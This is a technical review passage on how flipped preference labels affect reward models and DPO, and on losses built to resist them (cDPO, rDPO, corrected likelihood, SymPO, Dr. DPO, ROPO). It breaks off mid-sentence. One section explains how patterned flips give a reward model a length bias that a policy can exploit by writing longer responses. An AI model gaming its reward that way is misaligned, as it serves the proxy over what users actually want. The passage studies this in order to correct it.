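Early stopping can't be assumed to avoid most of the harm from flipped labels. That assumption relies on the common view that networks learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions late. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers fitted the wrong labels before the clean ones when each update used the whole dataset. The paper attributes this to the larger gradients that wrong labels can produce. Language models train on small batches, so the order may differ for them.

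Evidence is mixed on whether a second pass over the same data harms preference training. Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that its reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second pass, so it trained them in two stages on different data. In the language-model experiments by Luo and colleagues, a second pass helped. Plain DPO on data with flips had a win rate of about 30% against DPO on the original labels after one pass, and an average of 41% after two. Luo and colleagues trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, which leaves less room to memorise individual pairs.

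### Flips that follow a pattern

More data cannot correct for flips that depend on a feature of the responses. Suppose annotators care only about quality and prefer the better response with probability 0.9. The better response is longer in half the pairs, and none of those labels flip. It is shorter in the other half, and 40% of those labels flip, perhaps because tired annotators pick whichever response looks more thorough. The overall flip rate is 20%.

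| | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0 | 0.4 |
| Observed preference for the better response ($q$) | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Learned margin | 2.20 | 0.32 |

A linear reward has one weight for quality, $w_Q$, and one for length, $w_L$. If the two responses in every pair differ by one unit of each, the weights have to satisfy

$$w_Q + w_L = 2.20, \qquad w_Q - w_L = 0.32$$

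The solution is $w_Q = 1.26$ and $w_L = 0.94$. The model gives length almost as much weight as quality, though no annotator values length. Uniform flips at the same overall rate of 20% would give $w_Q = 1.05$ and $w_L = 0$.

Measuring preference accuracy on pairs like those in training would not detect the error, because both margins are positive. The error appears when the quality gap is smaller. If a short response is better by half a unit, its margin is $0.5 \times 1.26 - 0.94 = -0.31$, and the reward model picks the longer, worse response. Under uniform flips, the margin would be 0.52 and the model would still pick the better one. When two responses are equally good, the model trained on patterned flips gives the longer one a 0.72 probability of being preferred, so a policy that maximises this reward can increase it just by writing more.

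Luo and colleagues simulated a similar bias by concentrating flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features had a skewed distribution, the direction DPO learned was off by 16 degrees at 10% flips, 24 at 20%, 37 at 30% and 58 at 40%. The flips had much less effect on the direction when the features followed a bell curve, so a simulation with symmetric features can make patterned flips look harmless.

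Im and Li expect their theorem to extend to flip probabilities that vary between pairs, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$. The length example suggests that this is safe only when the variation is unrelated to the features, since both versions have the same average flip rate.

Uniform flips can also increase the influence of length, though in a different way. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.29 at 30% random swaps. A reward model can detect length easily but needs many clean examples to learn quality. Plausibly, the flips weakened what the model had learned about quality, so length accounted for more of the score.

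The evidence conflicts on whether flips do more harm among close pairs. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins or the 30% with the highest. Reversing the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the high-margin pairs left it largely intact. This is surprising, because the model should learn little from two nearly equal responses, whichever is labeled as preferred. Wang, Liu and colleagues found no such effect when they made flips more likely on pairs with similar scores. At average flip rates of 20% and 40%, the plain reward model's win rates were within about two points of those under uniform flips. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues reversed only some of the labels on close pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

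### How much performance flips cost

Gao and colleagues state in their abstract that a 10-point rise in the noise rate can lower win rate by 30 points. They tested a 770-million-parameter language model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and helpful dialogue. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of the small model's own responses, and treated those labels as correct. They then corrupted a known share of the labels and trained the small model on the result with DPO. To measure win rate, they used the same reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO.

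The 30-point figure applies only at the highest noise levels. Above 40% noise, where labels are nearly random, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Below 30% noise, the same increase lowered it by less than 10 points. Audits of HH-RLHF suggest that 11% to 16% of its labels are wrong, so the smaller figure is more relevant to ordinary datasets. Even at 45% noise, the trained policy won more than half the time, and only completely random labels made it worse than it was before training.

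Gao and colleagues also compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs, and found no significant difference at the same noise rate. None of the three was a directional bias like the one in the length example. Raising $\beta$ or the dropout rate, two standard ways to limit overfitting, generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse. These measures should have reduced the damage if memorisation had caused most of it, so the loss of usable data is the more likely cause here.

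Wang, Liu and colleagues used newer models and tested reward models directly with a best-of-20 design. For each of 1,000 test prompts, a model fine-tuned only on preferred responses generated 20 answers, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. GPT-5 then compared that answer with the fine-tuned model's default output. To test DPO, GPT-5 compared the trained policy's answer with the same default output.

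| Training method | Model | Dataset | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Reward model | Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Reward model | Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
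| DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

*Win rates in percent. HH is the helpful part of HH-RLHF, and TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit summaries.*

The flips must have changed which response the reward model scored highest. Best-of-20 uses only the order of the scores, so smaller margins alone would not have changed the win rate. In DPO, the effects of changed rankings and smaller margins are mixed, because a policy with smaller margins also stays closer to its reference.

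In every row, raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% does more damage than raising it from 0% to 20%. This fits the argument about effective dataset size, in which 20% flips leave at most 36% of that size and 40% flips leave at most 4%. The table's flip rates understate the total share of wrong labels, because HH-RLHF already contains errors. If 11% of its labels were already wrong, adding 20% and 40% random flips would bring the totals to about 27% and 42%.

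Qwen's 43.9% on HH could mean that the reward model learned to prefer bad answers, but even a reward model that picked at random might score below 50%. This would happen if the default output is the model's single most likely answer and is better than a typical sample. The drop of almost 20 points from the unmodified labels is still large. When the researchers used Qwen's reward models for full reinforcement learning on HH, the policy's win rate fell less, from 55.0% to 54.0% to 48.5%.

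A reward model's own scores do not reveal this damage. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to select among them, and scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. With 50% of labels swapped, selecting from more answers did not improve those scores. The corrupted model's own score for the selected answer still rose steadily with the number of answers, as the highest score must when it is taken from a larger set.

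## How can a loss correct for a single known flip rate?

If every label has the same known probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, the flip equation describes exactly how the recorded preferences differ from the true ones, and a modified loss can correct for the difference. Two such losses recover, on average, the margin that clean labels would have produced. Label smoothing, which many people try first, also uses $\varepsilon$ but shrinks the margin further.

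In the earlier example of 100 labels on pairs with $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clean labels would favour the higher-reward response 90 times and give a margin of 2.20. After flips, the count is 74 to 26, and plain DPO learns a margin of 1.05. The ordinary loss on a recorded label is $\ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$, and the loss on the same label reversed is $\ell(-d)$. Every formula below applies to both reward models and DPO.

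### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, described conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences & relationship to IPO*. A label that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ counts partly as recorded and partly as reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)$$

For a single label, this loss is lowest at $\sigma(d) = 1-\varepsilon$, which is a margin of 1.39 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The loss rises again at larger margins, which limits how strongly the model memorises flipped pairs.

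The cap does not correct for the flips, though. Each of the 74 labels for the higher-reward response now counts 0.8 for it and 0.2 against it, and each of the 26 others counts the opposite way. The smoothed total is $74 \times 0.8 + 26 \times 0.2 = 64.4$, so the model learns a probability of 0.644 and a margin of 0.59. Flips had already lowered the count from 90 to 74, and cDPO's smoothing applies the same flip equation again. Together, they multiply the probability's distance from one half by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 0.36$.

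In DPO, a lower $\beta$ can partly offset this shrinkage. The margin is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so a margin of 0.59 at $\beta = 0.027$ moves the policy as far from its reference as a margin of 2.20 at $\beta = 0.1$. But this value of $\beta$ is right only for pairs with $p = 0.9$. Smoothing keeps 36% of the clean margin at $p = 0.6$ and only 16% at $p = 0.99$, so no single $\beta$ can correct for both.

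### The debiased loss

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss whose average over the flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. They derived it by requiring the log-odds to stay the same with and without noise. A shorter route is to try a mixture $A\,\ell(d) + B\,\ell(-d)$ and solve for the coefficients. Let $d$ be the margin when the label records the true preference. The recorded label keeps that orientation with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average equals $\ell(d)$ if

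$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon B = 1, \qquad \varepsilon A + (1-\varepsilon)B = 0$$

The solution gives the debiased loss, rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Apart from the scaling, it differs from cDPO only in a minus sign. To check it, average over the two cases:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(d)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(d) = \ell(d)$$

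The $\ell(-d)$ terms cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$. The proof does not depend on the shape of $\ell$, so, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out, the same construction works for preference losses that use a hinge or a square instead of a logarithm.

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the loss is $\tfrac43\ell(d) - \tfrac13\ell(-d)$. With 74 labels for the higher-reward response and 26 against it, the total weight is $74 \times \tfrac43 - 26 \times \tfrac13 = 90$ in favour and $26 \times \tfrac43 - 74 \times \tfrac13 = 10$ against. These equal the clean counts, so the model learns the clean margin of 2.20.

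The method comes from research on classifiers. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues built the same kind of loss for two-class problems, with a separate flip rate for each class. Natarajan later co-wrote the rDPO paper. Patrini and colleagues extended the loss to many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2017) and called it the backward correction.

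### The corrected likelihood

Patrini and colleagues also described a forward correction, which leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. The model's $\sigma(d)$ is its estimate of the true preference. The flip equation turns this into a prediction about the recorded label, and training maximises the likelihood of the labels under that prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

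With enough data, the bracket matches the observed 0.74. This requires $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, since $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, so the margin is again 2.20. Statisticians have fitted models this way since at least 1988, when Copas applied the method to yes-or-no outcomes that may be recorded wrongly, in *Binary Regression Models for Contaminated Data*. The assumption by Christiano and colleagues (2017) that 10% of answers are random leads to the same formula.

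Wang, Liu and colleagues derive it for language models and call it URM when it trains a reward model and UDPO when it trains a policy. They start from what an ordinary model learns. If its margin on noisy labels is $d_{\text{noisy}}$, then the true margin satisfies

$$e^{d} = \frac{e^{d_{\text{noisy}}} - a}{1 - a\,e^{d_{\text{noisy}}}}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

In the example, $a = 0.25$ and $e^{d_{\text{noisy}}} = 0.74/0.26 = 2.85$, which gives $e^{d} = 9$, the odds for $p = 0.9$. One could train an ordinary reward model and convert its margins afterwards, but the formula works on pairs that have a label-like comparison, and reinforcement learning needs a score for one new response at a time. So they solve the equation for the noisy margin and substitute that into the ordinary loss:

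$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{URM/UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{d} + a}{e^{d} + 1}$$

This differs from the corrected likelihood above only by the constant $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which does not affect training. Xu and colleagues use the same likelihood with a separate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the corrected likelihood in 2024 but set it aside as biased, because its average over flips doesn't equal the clean DPO loss. Its minimum is still in the right place, though, and the minimum determines what a model learns from plentiful data. Wang, Liu and colleagues call their loss unbiased in this second sense. rDPO is unbiased in both senses when $\varepsilon$ is right.

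The cDPO loss, which uses label smoothing, is an upper bound on the corrected likelihood loss, as Luo and colleagues also note, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The two losses are equal at $d = 0$. At the true margin of 2.20, the cDPO loss is 0.55 and the corrected likelihood loss is 0.30. The gap widens as the margin grows, which explains why minimising the cDPO loss produces margins that are too small.

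### How hard each pair pushes

Under plain DPO, the gradient that raises a pair's margin $d$ is $1 - \sigma(d)$. All four losses have a gradient of the form $t - \sigma(d)$ and differ only in $t$, the target for the model's probability $\sigma(d)$.

| Loss | Target $t$ | $\sigma(d) = 0.01$ | $0.1$ | $0.5$ | $0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1$ | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| cDPO | $1-\varepsilon = 0.80$ | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
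| rDPO | $\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1.33$ | 1.32 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Corrected likelihood | chance that the label is right, given $\sigma(d)$ | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

*Gradient weights at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The columns give the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label.*

In the corrected likelihood, the target $t$ is the probability that the label matches the true preference, given by Bayes' rule: $t = (1-\varepsilon)\sigma(d)\,/\,[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\sigma(-d)]$. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the model gives a label a probability of $\sigma(d) = 0.1$, then $t = 0.08/0.26 = 0.31$ and the weight is $t - \sigma(d) = 0.21$. A label to which the model gives a very low probability is probably a flip, so it has little influence.

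rDPO goes the other way. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.33$ to every DPO weight, so a flipped pair pushes in the wrong direction harder than it would under DPO. The method compensates by pushing harder on every other pair too. At a margin of 2.20, the 74 agreeing labels pull up with a total force of $74 \times 0.43 = 32$, and the 26 dissenting ones pull down with $26 \times 1.23 = 32$. For the corrected likelihood both totals are 5.4. Under plain DPO they are an unbalanced 7.4 and 23.4.

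Opposing forces of 32 cancel as well as opposing forces of 5.4, provided the pairs share the features in question. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues concede that rDPO updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but argue that the updates point in the right direction on average because fewer than half the labels are flipped. This argument doesn't cover features that occur in only one pair. For those features, memorisation should be faster with rDPO than with DPO, because rDPO's weight is 1.23 and DPO's is 0.90.

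The corrected likelihood also gives little weight to a correct label when the model strongly favors the wrong response, because the label looks the same as a flip. At $\sigma(d) = 0.01$, the weight is only 0.03, so training will be slow to correct a strong mistaken preference that the model already has. DPO training starts every pair at $\sigma(d) = 0.5$, where the weight is 0.30, so the policy has some time to learn the general preference before the loss reduces the weight of pairs that contradict it.

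The largest possible weight also falls as the assumed flip rate rises. It is $(1-\sqrt{a})/(1+\sqrt{a})$, or 0.33 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 0.10 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. To avoid retuning the learning rate, Wang, Liu and colleagues offer variants, α-URM and α-UDPO, that divide the loss by this maximum weight. This rescaling doesn't change where the loss has its minimum.

### Why the debiased loss has no floor

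rDPO's target of 1.33 is not a possible probability. However confident the model becomes, the weight on a label never drops below 0.33, and the loss on that label never stops falling. As $d$ grows, $\ell(d)$ goes to zero while $\ell(-d)$ approaches $d$, so the loss approaches $-d/3$. It is −0.63 at a margin of 2.20 and −6.7 at a margin of 20.

The total loss on a group of similar pairs has a minimum at a finite margin only if the share of dissenting labels is greater than $\varepsilon$. Large samples meet this condition in the example, where 26% of labels dissent and $\varepsilon$ is 20%. In a group of ten, however, there is about a 22% chance that at most one label dissents, and then the rDPO loss has no minimum. If each pair has a single label and the network is large enough to treat each pair separately, every group contains only one label, so none can dissent and the loss again has no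 minimum.

The corrected likelihood is also highest at an infinite margin in these cases, but its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and the loss on one label stays between 0.22 and 1.61. Training with rDPO depends more than training with this loss on a small learning rate, a short schedule or another limit on the margins.

Single rDPO losses are noisy even where the average is right. At the true margin of 2.20 an unflipped label has a loss of −0.63 and a flipped one 3.04. With 20% flips these average to 0.105, the clean loss, but the standard deviation is about 1.5. In general the variance is

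$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance stays bounded for the loss before division by $1-2\varepsilon$. Leaving out the division doesn't change which policy minimises the loss, but it shrinks both the useful part of the gradient and the noise, so the ratio of useful gradient to noise still falls as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half.

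### The error bound

The main theorem in *Provably Robust DPO* limits how far the learned weights can be from the best ones. It is easiest to read for a log-linear policy, where training adjusts only $k$ weights on top of fixed features. Let $N$ be the number of pairs and $s$ the slope of the sigmoid at the largest margin the policy can produce. If the training pairs differ along every feature direction, then with high probability

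$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{s\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}\right)$$

where $\hat\theta$ holds the learned weights and $\theta^*$ the weights of the optimal policy. The shortfall in expected reward obeys a bound of the same form, multiplied by a factor that grows when the reference policy rarely produces the kinds of response that matter.

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the bound for DPO on clean labels, so flips multiply that bound by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 at 20% flips, 5 at 40% and 10 at 45%. Because the error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, offsetting this takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. rDPO removes the systematic error, but neither it nor any other loss can recover the information that flips destroy.

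The bound is less informative about real training than its simple form suggests. The slope $s$ is 0.09 if margins never exceed 2.2 and 0.007 if they can reach 5, so the guarantee is very loose for a policy with large margins. The proof also assumes a limit on the size of the weights, which rules out the runaway margins described above. When training changes the whole network, the theorem has an extra term that more data does not shrink. The guarantee is best understood as describing how much flips degrade a well-behaved model when $\varepsilon$ is known exactly.

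### Assuming the wrong flip rate

In practice the assumed rate, $\hat\varepsilon$, will differ from the true one. On plentiful data, rDPO and the corrected likelihood both infer the true preference by running the flip equation backwards:

$$\hat p = \frac{q - \hat\varepsilon}{1 - 2\hat\varepsilon}$$

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects the margin only partially. If 20% of labels are flipped and the developer assumes 10%, then $\hat p = 0.64/0.8 = 0.8$ and the margin is 1.39, between DPO's 1.05 and the true 2.20.

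According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, overestimating the flip rate is harmless. They prove that their loss still reaches the correct optimum whenever $\hat\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the true rate, a property they call parameter downward compatibility. They therefore advise setting $a$ high enough to cover any plausible noise, and they give the same advice when flip probabilities vary between pairs.

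The proof assumes that the true preference is certain, $p = 1$, so the correct margin is infinite. If 10% of labels are flipped, $q = 0.9$, and a loss that assumes a 20% flip rate gives $\hat p = 0.7/0.6 = 1.17$. No probability can exceed 1, so the model pushes the margin up without limit, as it would with clean labels.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferences are rarely certain. With $p = 0.9$ and a true flip rate of 10%, $q = 0.82$. Assuming 20% gives $\hat p = 0.62/0.6 = 1.03$, and the margin again grows without limit, but this time the correct value is 2.20. Weaker preferences keep a finite margin that is too large:

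| True preference ($p$) | Recorded preference ($q$) | Uncorrected margin | Margin with $\hat\varepsilon = 0.1$ (correct) | Margin with $\hat\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 2.20 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 4.60 | no limit |

*The true flip rate is 10% in every row.*

As long as $\hat\varepsilon$ is below one half, $\hat p$ is above one half exactly when $q$ is, so the model still prefers the right response in each compared pair. But with the overestimate, the model no longer learns how strong the preference is. The last two rows have the same infinite optimum, even though annotators are much surer in one than in the other. How far a DPO policy then moves from its reference depends on when training stops.

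The experiments in the UDPO paper could not have revealed this. The simulation uses a single pair whose true preference is certain, so an assumed rate of 40% works for true rates of both 20% and 40%. In the language-model tests on HH-RLHF, α-UDPO did best with larger values of $a$ at every level of added flips, while plain UDPO was more sensitive to the choice of $a$. These results support a high setting, but the tests measured win rates, which can stay high or even rise when a policy orders responses correctly but exaggerates the margins.

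The claim that rDPO lacks this tolerance needs qualifying, because both losses imply the same $\hat p$ and so the same ordering. They differ in how fast the margin diverges. In the case with $p = 0.9$, a true flip rate of 10% and an assumed rate of 20%, the average upward push at a margin of 5 is 0.040 for rDPO and 0.0006 for the corrected likelihood. The second push is negligible over a training run of ordinary length. UDPO is therefore safer when the flip rate is uncertain, though for a different reason than the one in the proof.

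### Choosing the rate

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that $\varepsilon$ is known, but they propose tuning it by cross-validation. They set it to 0.1 for both cDPO and rDPO in their tests on human dialogue preferences. Wang, Liu and colleagues also treat $a$ as a setting to tune.

The held-out pairs used to tune $\hat\varepsilon$ contain flipped labels too. Preference accuracy is fairly robust to these flips. A model that is right on a share $A$ of clean labels matches a share $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)A$ of the noisy ones, so the better model still scores higher on average. The difference between models shrinks, though. At 20% flips, true accuracies of 70% and 72% appear as 62.0% and 63.2%. Accuracy also depends only on the sign of each margin, so settings of $\hat\varepsilon$ that produce the same ordering get the same score whether or not their margins are right.

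The ordinary loss on held-out pairs wrongly favours the uncorrected model. In the running example, it averages 0.57 at DPO's margin of 1.05 and 0.68 at the true margin of 2.20. The corrected likelihood can't show which model is better either, because different combinations of $p$ and $\varepsilon$ predict the same labels.

Very clear pairs can also give an upper limit on the flip rate. Under a single flip rate, $q$ never exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, so if the labels on some group of these pairs favour the better response 95% of the time, the rate is at most 5%, even if labels on harder pairs are less consistent. A second option is to have trusted people relabel a random sample. Checking 500 pairs would estimate a rate of 20% to within about 3.5 points, although some of the differences would be genuine disagreements rather than flips, making the estimate too high.

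Assuming a modest flip rate, such as 0.1, is a sensible starting point for rDPO, because an underestimate only leaves part of the distortion uncorrected. A higher rate is easier to justify for UDPO, mainly when the goal is to order responses correctly.

### Where the losses are available

TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, includes rDPO. According to the *DPO Trainer* documentation, users select it with the loss type "robust" and enter the flip rate as "label_smoothing", which must be at least 0 and below 0.5. The example configuration in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* sets "label_smoothing" to 0.1. EasyDeL, another training library, also lists a "robust" loss and a "label_smoothing" setting.

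That setting is easy to misuse because its name can also refer to cDPO. According to an earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, passing "label_smoothing" on its own gives cDPO, and adding the "robust" loss type gives rDPO. cDPO no longer appears in the list of loss types. In torchtune, a PyTorch fine-tuning library, a setting with the same name gives cDPO. The difference matters because the two losses move the margin in opposite directions. With the 74-to-26 labels of the running example, a value of 0.1 lowers DPO's margin from 1.05 to 0.81 under cDPO and raises it to 1.39 under rDPO.

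TRL's list doesn't include URM or UDPO. Wang, Liu and colleagues have published their code, and adding the loss to an existing trainer mostly means replacing $\sigma(d)$ with $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\sigma(-d)$ inside the logarithm.

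## How can a loss resist flips when the rate is unknown?

rDPO and the corrected likelihood both need a value for $\varepsilon$, which developers rarely know. Other losses do without one. They limit how hard a pair can push once the model strongly contradicts its label, on the assumption that such labels are often flips.

### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if $\ell(d) + \ell(-d) = K$ for every margin $d$, where $K$ is a constant. Let $d$ be the margin when the label records the true preference. If labels flip with probability $\varepsilon$, the average loss is

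$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-d) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\big(K - \ell(d)\big)$$
$$= (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon K$$

If $\ell(d) + \ell(-d)$ is the same at every margin $d$, uniform flips only rescale the objective and add a constant. The model with the lowest average loss on clean labels then also has the lowest on flipped ones, for any flip rate $\varepsilon$ below one half. DPO's loss lacks this property because the sum is 1.39 at a margin of zero and 2.41 at a margin of 2.2.

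Nishimori and colleagues brought this result from classification to preference data. Their method, SymPO, keeps DPO's margin but replaces the logarithmic loss with a symmetric one. The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-d)$, is the probability that the model gives to the reverse of the label. The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 between $d = -1$ and $d = 1$ and is flat elsewhere, so pairs outside that range have no effect on training. The unhinged loss, $1 - d$, is linear everywhere. Symmetry alone doesn't make a loss good. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits with clean labels, the unhinged loss did clearly worse than the logarithmic one.

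Differentiating the symmetry condition shows that the loss has the same slope at margin $d$ as at $-d$, so opposing labels on the same pair have equal and opposite gradients. With 74 labels for the higher-reward response and 26 against it, the net gradient therefore favors the majority at every margin, and the margin grows without limit. The same happens at 51 to 49, so a model trained with a symmetric loss learns which response people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

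Nishimori and colleagues accept this limit and prove that the right order is enough for the trained policy to earn a higher true reward than its reference policy. They don't show how large the improvement is, and they assume unlimited data in which any two responses might be compared.

It also assumes that flips are unrelated to the pair's content. If each pair has its own flip probability, the factor becomes $1-2\varepsilon_x$, and flips change the pairs' relative weights. Directional flips can do more damage. In the earlier example, people were evenly divided between a long and a short response, but flips raised the recorded preference for the long one to 0.6. DPO would learn a margin of 0.41 from those labels, while a symmetric loss would keep raising the margin.

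### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, give each pair in a batch a weight that depends on how well the model already agrees with its label. They choose the weights that make the labels look as probable as possible, subject to a limit on how far the weights can move from equality. The solution is

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma(d_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\operatorname{mean}_j\,\sigma(d_j)^{1/\beta'}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \operatorname{mean}_i\,\sigma(d_i)^{1/\beta'}$$

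The second temperature, $\beta'$, controls how uneven the weights are. In the paper's example, a batch contains a correct pair with $\log\sigma(d) = -0.1$ and a flipped pair with $\log\sigma(d) = -1.0$. Their weights are about 2 and 0 at $\beta' = 0.1$, and 1.42 and 0.58 at the default of $\beta' = 1$. As $\beta'$ grows, the weights approach equality and the method approaches DPO.

Dr. DPO gives more weight to the pairs that the model already fits. Distributionally robust optimisation, which the method is named after, normally does the opposite. It trains a model for the worst plausible reweighting of its data, which would put more weight on pairs with a high loss, including the flipped ones.

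Under DPO, a pair whose label the model contradicts, with $\sigma(d) = 0.1$, has nine times the gradient weight of a pair with $\sigma(d) = 0.9$. Dr. DPO reduces this ratio to 3 at $\beta' = 2$, 1 at $\beta' = 1$, and 1/9 at $\beta' = 0.5$.

The equality at $\beta' = 1$ follows from the form of the loss, which is then $-\log \operatorname{mean}\,\sigma(d)$. Minimising it maximises the average of $\sigma(d)$, as the sigmoid loss also does. On the full dataset, default Dr. DPO therefore has the same optimum as a symmetric loss, and the two-line proof applies to it. Splitting the data into batches rescales each batch's gradient but leaves the relative weights within the batch unchanged.

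Wu and colleagues recommend the default $\beta'$ but found that the best value falls as the flip rate rises, so anyone who tunes $\beta'$ is still guessing how noisy the labels are.

### ROPO

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, add the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss instead of replacing it. The final version of their paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The combined loss is

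$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[-\log\sigma(d) + \alpha\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

with $\alpha = 14$ in the main experiments. The factor in front keeps the largest gradient weight at 1. As the model contradicts a label more and more strongly, the weight falls to 0.25, whereas it would rise to 1 under DPO and fall to zero under the sigmoid loss. The DPO part also keeps margins finite. With 74 labels against 26, ROPO's best margin is about 3.3, which is above the true 2.20, just as DPO's 1.05 is below it.

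ROPO repeatedly drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and trains on the rest. Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss would make a poor filter. They show that, with 30% flips and true preferences of 60%, the DPO loss reliably separates flips from correct labels only once the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values, while the sigmoid loss can do so from up to 50 points away.

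However, the DPO loss, the sigmoid loss and their mixture all fall as the margin rises, so for any given model they rank the pairs identically and would remove the same ones. ROPO's advantage has to come from the margins that its training produces. On Reddit summaries with added flips, flips made up about 60% of the highest-loss fifth of pairs after ROPO training, compared with 34% after DPO training.

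Dropping a pair also removes its prompt, which may matter. To recover the prompt, ROPO generates new responses and pairs each one separately with the two original responses, always marking the new response as rejected. It then adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training set. Marking new responses as rejected becomes harder to justify once the model writes better answers than the dataset contains.

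Choosing what share of pairs to remove also requires a guess about the noise. Liang and colleagues recommend 20% but acknowledge that removing a fixed share can discard too many pairs or too few.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, want a flipped pair's effect to vanish when the model is sure that the label is wrong. They measure the effect with the influence function, a tool from robust statistics. Let $\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the parameters that training reaches when a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is flipped. The influence function is the rate at which they begin to move as flips enter clean data:

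$$\mathrm{IF} = \frac{d\theta(\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{flipped}}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(d)\big]$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the clean loss and describes how strongly the clean data constrain the parameters. At the clean optimum, the clean pairs' gradients average to zero, so only the flipped pairs' gradients remain in the formula.

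A loss is redescending if the influence of a flipped pair returns to zero as its margin goes to minus infinity. DPO's gradient weight approaches 1 in that limit, so a flipped pair keeps its full influence no matter how implausible its label is. The weights under cDPO and rDPO don't return to zero either.

Maximum likelihood, on which DPO rests, is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence between the data and the model. Hölder-DPO uses a different divergence, which gives the loss

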